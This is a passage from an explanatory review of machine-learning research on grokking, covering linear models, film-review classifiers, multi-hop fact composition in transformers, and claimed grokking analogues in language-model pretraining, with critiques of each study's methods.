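A linear model that predicts numbers has no standard measure of accuracy, so Levi and colleagues followed *Omnigrok* and counted a prediction as correct if its squared error was below a threshold, ε. In their model, accuracy reaches 95 per cent when the loss falls to ε/4. If the test loss is 380 times the training loss when the training loss reaches that level, test accuracy is only about 8 per cent. Both losses keep shrinking at nearly the same exponential rate, and test accuracy reaches 95 per cent when the test loss also falls to ε/4, without any abrupt change in the student. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and doesn't mark a change from memorising to understanding.

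They limit this claim. In their model, accuracy depends only on the loss, which they describe as a useful peculiarity that more general settings lack. The test loss in their model can also only fall, so a threshold on it can't produce the loss curves seen in two other experiments. In Power and colleagues' division run, the test loss rose until about step 100,000, and in Nanda and colleagues' run, it stayed flat for 8,000 epochs before dropping.

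The threshold doesn't explain the delay in ridge regression either. With the zero teacher and the settings above, the training loss would have shrunk by a factor of about 10²⁰ by step 5,000, ignoring rounding, while the test loss would still be around a third of its starting value. There would be a delay under any reasonable definition of a good prediction. Linear models can therefore grok for at least two reasons. In Levi and colleagues' version, the two losses stay within a fixed ratio late in training, and the threshold turns that ratio into a long delay. In ridge regression, the training loss falls far below the test loss, and the gap lasts until weight decay brings the test loss down.

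### How defenders can answer

Miller and colleagues keep most of the conditions but state them in terms of solutions instead of circuits. They propose that grokking occurs when solutions with low error and high complexity are easy to reach, solutions with low error and low complexity are harder to reach, and regularisation can lead from the complex solutions to the simple ones without the loss having to rise. They also assume that simpler solutions generalise better on the task. This account covers neural networks, Gaussian processes and ridge regression. It doesn't cover Levi and colleagues' student model, and Miller and colleagues don't claim that it describes the only route to grokking, since networks can grok without an explicit penalty.

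Another answer is to restrict the claim to networks that can solve a task with either of two circuits, since those are the networks in which Varma and colleagues set out to explain grokking. A similar accuracy curve with a different cause doesn't refute their explanation, but it does make the curve poor evidence for it. It also means that the conditions aren't necessary for everything that counts as grokking by the usual definition.

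Defenders then need another way to recognise the cases their explanation covers, and ungrokking could provide one. If Levi and colleagues' student has learned the teacher's weights and continues training on a subset of the examples, its training loss is already zero, so without weight decay its weights don't change. In ridge regression, weight decay would slowly erase the part of the weights that the remaining examples no longer determine. With 1,000 random features, a student left with 500 examples would lose about half of the teacher's weights, measured by squared norm, and one left with 250 would lose about three-quarters. The loss would therefore grow in proportion to the number of examples removed. In modular addition, test accuracy instead fell steeply around a particular dataset size, as one would expect if the network were switching between two separate solutions.

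## Whether the conditions carry over to language and other natural data

Modular addition has one exact rule that covers every case, whereas a language model needs many circuits, which it learns at different times. This weakens the condition that the problem must be hard, because some parts are hard and others easy. Suppose a test contains twenty equally common kinds of question, each with its own rule, and a network groks one kind every 100 epochs. Its overall accuracy climbs in small steps for 2,000 epochs, even if it learns each rule as suddenly as it would learn modular addition. To see grokking, a researcher would have to test each kind of question separately.

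Natural data also have partial rules, which weaken the condition that the rule must take less memory than memorising the examples. The word "excellent" usually marks a favourable film review, so a network can use the word as a rule and memorise only the exceptions. Storing 21,000 positive or negative labels takes 21,000 bits. If a simple rule gets 80 per cent of them right, recording which ones it gets wrong takes about 15,200 bits, and at 95 per cent it takes about 6,000. Each improvement to the rule saves some memory, so there may be no single point at which the network should switch from memorising to the rule.

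Limited data is the hardest condition to apply to large language models, because they train on most of their text about once. They have little chance to memorise a passage by repetition, and their loss on a passage they have not yet trained on already measures generalisation.

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) shows partial solutions in a controlled task. A transformer predicts sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before it. It can memorise the random processes that generated its training sequences, or infer a new process from the sequence it is reading. With either method, it can use only how often each symbol occurs, or also how often one symbol follows another. During training, the loss levelled off near the values expected for these different solutions. When the training data contained enough different processes, the network moved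 sharply to the full general solution without first memorising.

### Grokking on film reviews

In *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024) produced grokking on natural text by changing the training settings. They trained a one-layer transformer to classify 21,072 IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. Following *Omnigrok*, they made the starting weights ten times their usual size and used a weak weight decay of 0.01. The network had memorised its training set by step 20,000, but its accuracy on unseen reviews stayed near 50 per cent. After about 350,000 steps, or 2,100 passes through the data, this accuracy jumped to about 87 per cent.

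The settings could account for much of this delay. At their learning rate of 0.001, weight decay shrinks every weight by one part in 100,000 per step. If the learning rate stayed constant and nothing else changed the weights, undoing the tenfold enlargement would take

ln(10) × 100,000 ≈ 230,000 steps.

The experiment shows that a network can grok on natural text, but not that networks normally do.

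Accuracy changed less sharply with the amount of data than in modular addition. The network reached about 67 per cent accuracy with small shares of the IMDB reviews and about 80 per cent with more. On the larger Yelp dataset, Zhu and colleagues saw delayed generalisation when they used 10 per cent of the 352,232 training reviews. With larger shares, the network memorised and generalised at about the same time. Cutting the data from 100 to 10 per cent lowered performance by only about 5 per cent.

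Zhu and colleagues suggest that the transition is smoother because the datasets are larger and language needs messier internal representations. Partial rules may also make it smoother, because a network that has learned a few words that reliably predict the answer already does better than chance. The experiments can't separate these explanations because the researchers also used different weight decay and a different kind of transformer for modular addition.

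They found a similar threshold on a medical question-answering task with 6,500 training examples, and describe this as a case study of instruction tuning. But they trained a one-layer network from scratch on this single task, whereas instruction tuning usually means teaching an already trained language model to follow many kinds of request.

### Do larger networks need more data?

Zhu and colleagues also varied the width of their network from 16 to 256 and trained it on between 10 and 100 per cent of the IMDB reviews. Wider networks and deeper networks needed more reviews to reach 80 per cent accuracy. Huang and colleagues found the opposite for modular addition, where wider networks needed fewer examples.

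The two groups' definitions don't explain the disagreement, because both measured the data needed to reach a given accuracy. Zhu and colleagues define the critical data size as the smallest number of examples at which average test accuracy reaches a chosen level. They used 80 per cent, while Huang and colleagues required nearly perfect accuracy. Zhu and colleagues point out that their definition differs from that of Varma and colleagues, which compares the memorising and generalising circuits.

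The difference between the tasks is a more plausible explanation. A wider network may find the exact rule for modular addition sooner. For film reviews, a narrow network can reach 80 per cent accuracy with a few word-level cues, while a wider one has more ways to fit individual reviews.

In Huang and colleagues' experiment, test accuracy also dipped as networks became large enough to memorise all the data. The film-review networks were probably too large to be in that range. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, a network of width 16 would have 160,000 weights for its words alone. At the storage rate that Song and Ye measured, these weights could hold about 125,000 bits, six times as many as the review labels require.

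The settings are at least as plausible an explanation. Every film-review network started with enlarged weights, which may have hindered wider networks more than narrow ones. Zhu and colleagues suspect that their simple configuration makes language tasks unusually difficult. They varied the width only on film reviews, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the task from the effect of the settings. Repeating it on modular addition with enlarged starting weights would help to separate them.

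### Learning to combine stored facts

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied a task closer to what language models do with knowledge. A model that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in" without writing out the intermediate step. They generated 2,000 artificial people or things, each with 20 random facts, and trained an eight-layer transformer on all these facts and on some of the facts that follow from combining two of them.

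In their main run, the training set had 7.2 derived facts for every basic fact used to derive them. After about 14,000 steps, the network had fitted its training set but got at most 9.2 per cent of unseen combinations right. It approached perfect accuracy on these only after around 50 times as many steps. This delay meets the usual definition of grokking, and it occurred with ordinary starting weights and a weight decay of 0.1.

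The researchers traced how the network's answers depended on its internal states. After grokking, the lower layers looked up the first fact and identified Michelle, and the upper layers looked up her year of birth. This second lookup developed mostly during the long delay. Before that, the network had probably memorised each combination directly.

The network learned only part of the rule. Wang and colleagues showed it 5 per cent of the basic facts individually but never in combinations. After 2 million steps, it still had not learned to combine these facts with each other. Their explanation is that the upper layers store a second copy of a fact only if training has used it as the second step of a combination. When they made the upper and lower layers share weights, the network learned to combine the held-back facts, but much more slowly. Ordinary transformers also succeeded when the task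 was to compare two people's ages, because they could look up both facts in the same layers.

Other studies found similar limits. *How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) describes three stages: models memorise, then combine familiar facts, then use held-back facts as the first step but not the second. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given natural-language questions failed to combine facts even when they answered 97 per cent of single-fact questions correctly. Training on combinations helped with new questions about the people in those combinations, but never with people who had appeared only in single facts. A network can therefore have a circuit that generalises to unseen inputs without having learned the full rule.

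### The ratio or the amount?

Wang and colleagues argue that grokking depends on the ratio of derived to basic facts rather than on the amount of data. Raising the ratio shortened the delay. At a ratio of 18, the network got 96.7 per cent of unseen combinations right before it had finished fitting the training set. When they kept the ratio at 9 and changed the number of people and things, the gap between the training and test curves, measured in epochs, stayed about the same.

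They explain this by counting the facts that each circuit has to store. If there are A basic facts and φ derived facts for each one, then

facts stored by memorising = A × (1 + φ)

facts stored by the rule ≤ 2 × A.

The rule needs at most two copies of every basic fact, one in the lower layers and one in the upper. The main run has 38,000 basic facts (A) and a φ of 7.2, so memorising requires storing about 312,000 facts and the rule at most 76,000. Doubling the number of people and things doubles both figures, so their ratio stays the same. A larger φ increases the number of facts that memorising must store, but doesn't change the limit for the rule.

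This agrees with the cost argument for modular addition, except that each new person adds facts that both circuits have to store. The evidence suggests that no single critical number of examples applies to worlds of every size. In a world of fixed size, raising the ratio still means adding examples.

The ratio is also hard to separate from the share of possible combinations in the training set, because Wang and colleagues always gave each person or thing 20 facts. Each basic fact leads to about 19 combinations in this design, so a ratio of 7.2 covers about 38 per cent of them and a ratio of 18 about 95 per cent. Changing the number of facts per person or thing would show whether the ratio or the share matters.

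Their count doesn't give a critical ratio either. The upper layers need at most one extra copy for each derived fact, so by this count the rule never requires storing more facts than memorising does. The count explains why a higher ratio favours the rule, but a lower limit on the ratio would have to come from something the count leaves out, such as the added complexity of connecting the two steps.

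The amount of data can still matter when the rule changes. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained models to combine two, three or four facts and found that the data required grew exponentially with the number of facts. This may again partly reflect the share of possible combinations that appear in training, since each extra fact multiplies the number of combinations.

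### Adding synthetic facts to real questions

*Grokking in the Wild* (Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci, 2025) applied the idea of a critical ratio to questions based on Wikipedia. The original dataset had about one derived fact for every two basic ones. A transformer trained on its comparison questions reached 100 per cent training accuracy, but its test accuracy did not improve late in training.

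The researchers used a language model to generate more facts and questions. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded 120 basic and 60 derived facts to 1,000 and 8,000. For composition questions, which chain facts together, they expanded 200 and 100 to 800 and 5,000. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch for up to about 300,000 steps and reported the best of three runs:

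| Task | Ratio after expansion | Accuracy on new combinations of familiar facts | Accuracy on facts never combined in training | The latter without expansion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 8 | 100% | 96% | 59% |
| Composition | 6.25 | 93% | 7% | 3% |

Abramov and colleagues define grokking as a delayed rise in accuracy on facts that the network has never combined. By that definition, the network grokked comparison questions but not composition questions, as Wang and colleagues had found with artificial data. When Abramov's team replaced the short factual statements with full Wikipedia paragraphs, training slowed and accuracy on such facts improved only modestly.

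The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the ratio, because the expansion also increased the number of comparison facts fiftyfold. The comparison questions cover a narrow subject. They have yes-or-no answers, so a guess is right about half the time and 59 per cent was barely above chance. Abramov and colleagues take 3.6 as the minimum ratio for slow generalisation, but it was only the lowest ratio tested in Wang and colleagues' comparison experiments.

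### When a model sees its text once

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion parameters that saw most of its training text about once. They examined ten versions of the model saved at different points in training. They counted a passage as memorised once its loss was low and stayed close to its final value. To measure generalisation, they briefly trained each version to follow instructions and tested it on questions about mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. They report that scores improved after the loss on related training passages had levelled off, and that the delay was longer for passages whose loss levelled off later.

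Li and colleagues stretch the definition of grokking in two ways. Low loss on a passage doesn't show that the model has memorised it, and they acknowledge that the loss may settle before the model has seen the passage. Answering the test questions is also a different task from predicting the training text. A model may become good at predicting mathematical writing before it can solve mathematical problems simply because the problems are harder.

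The way the researchers grouped the data adds to the difficulty. They sorted passages by when their loss settled and questions by when the model began to answer them consistently, then paired groups with similar content. Because the questions were sorted this way, accuracy in each group is bound to rise around the time used to select it. They also concentrated on passages that settled early, which left more time for test accuracy to rise afterwards. Their results show that benchmark scores can improve while the training loss barely changes, but this may be ordinary late improvement rather than a switch from memorising to a rule.

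They also tracked which of the model's specialised subnetworks processed each passage. These routes became more alike across passages after the loss had settled, and this correlated strongly with test scores. However, the correlations come from at most ten versions of one model, and two quantities that both change steadily during training will correlate even if neither causes the other. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* argues more generally that similar learning curves can have different causes.

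Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) come closer to the usual comparison of training and test examples in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They criticise Li and colleagues for defining grokking by training loss without a held-out set, and for training the models further before testing them. They trained their own models, which had 35 to 130 million parameters, on web text for 2,000 steps. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the models scored a grammatical sentence, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch", higher than an ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketches".

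They divided the sentence pairs by whether a key phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. They measured the delay as the number of training steps between the model reaching 80 per cent accuracy on pairs with a seen phrase and reaching 80 per cent on the rest. For the 60-million-parameter model, which they trained three times, the delays ranged from 100 to 900 steps across five kinds of grammar test.

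Those five were selected from 67 tests. Muckatira and colleagues excluded 19 tests that the model learned too early and 27 on which it never reached 80 per cent. Further requirements left six, and they dropped one because it showed no delay. The delays in the other five are still informative, because random divisions of the same sizes did not reproduce them. But the random divisions did not control for word frequency, and phrases in the training text probably contain more common words, which a model learns sooner.

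The link to memorising is also uncertain. A phrase counted as seen if it appeared anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model already preferred the right sentence when the phrase appeared. Accuracy of 80 per cent, where guessing gives 50, is also well short of fitting a training set. Muckatira and colleagues call the effect an analogue of grokking, and note that models may have been trained on other phrases that follow the same grammatical rule.

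*Language Models "Grok" to Copy* (2024) uses "grokking" to describe a late improvement in copying text from earlier in a passage. Three models trained with different batch sizes developed this ability after about 38,000 updates, although they had seen different amounts of text by then. This suggests that some abilities in language models are slow to learn regardless of the amount of data, as the first condition requires. The result doesn't show that the models had memorised anything first. Nanda and Lieberum's small transformer made a similar jump without memorising.
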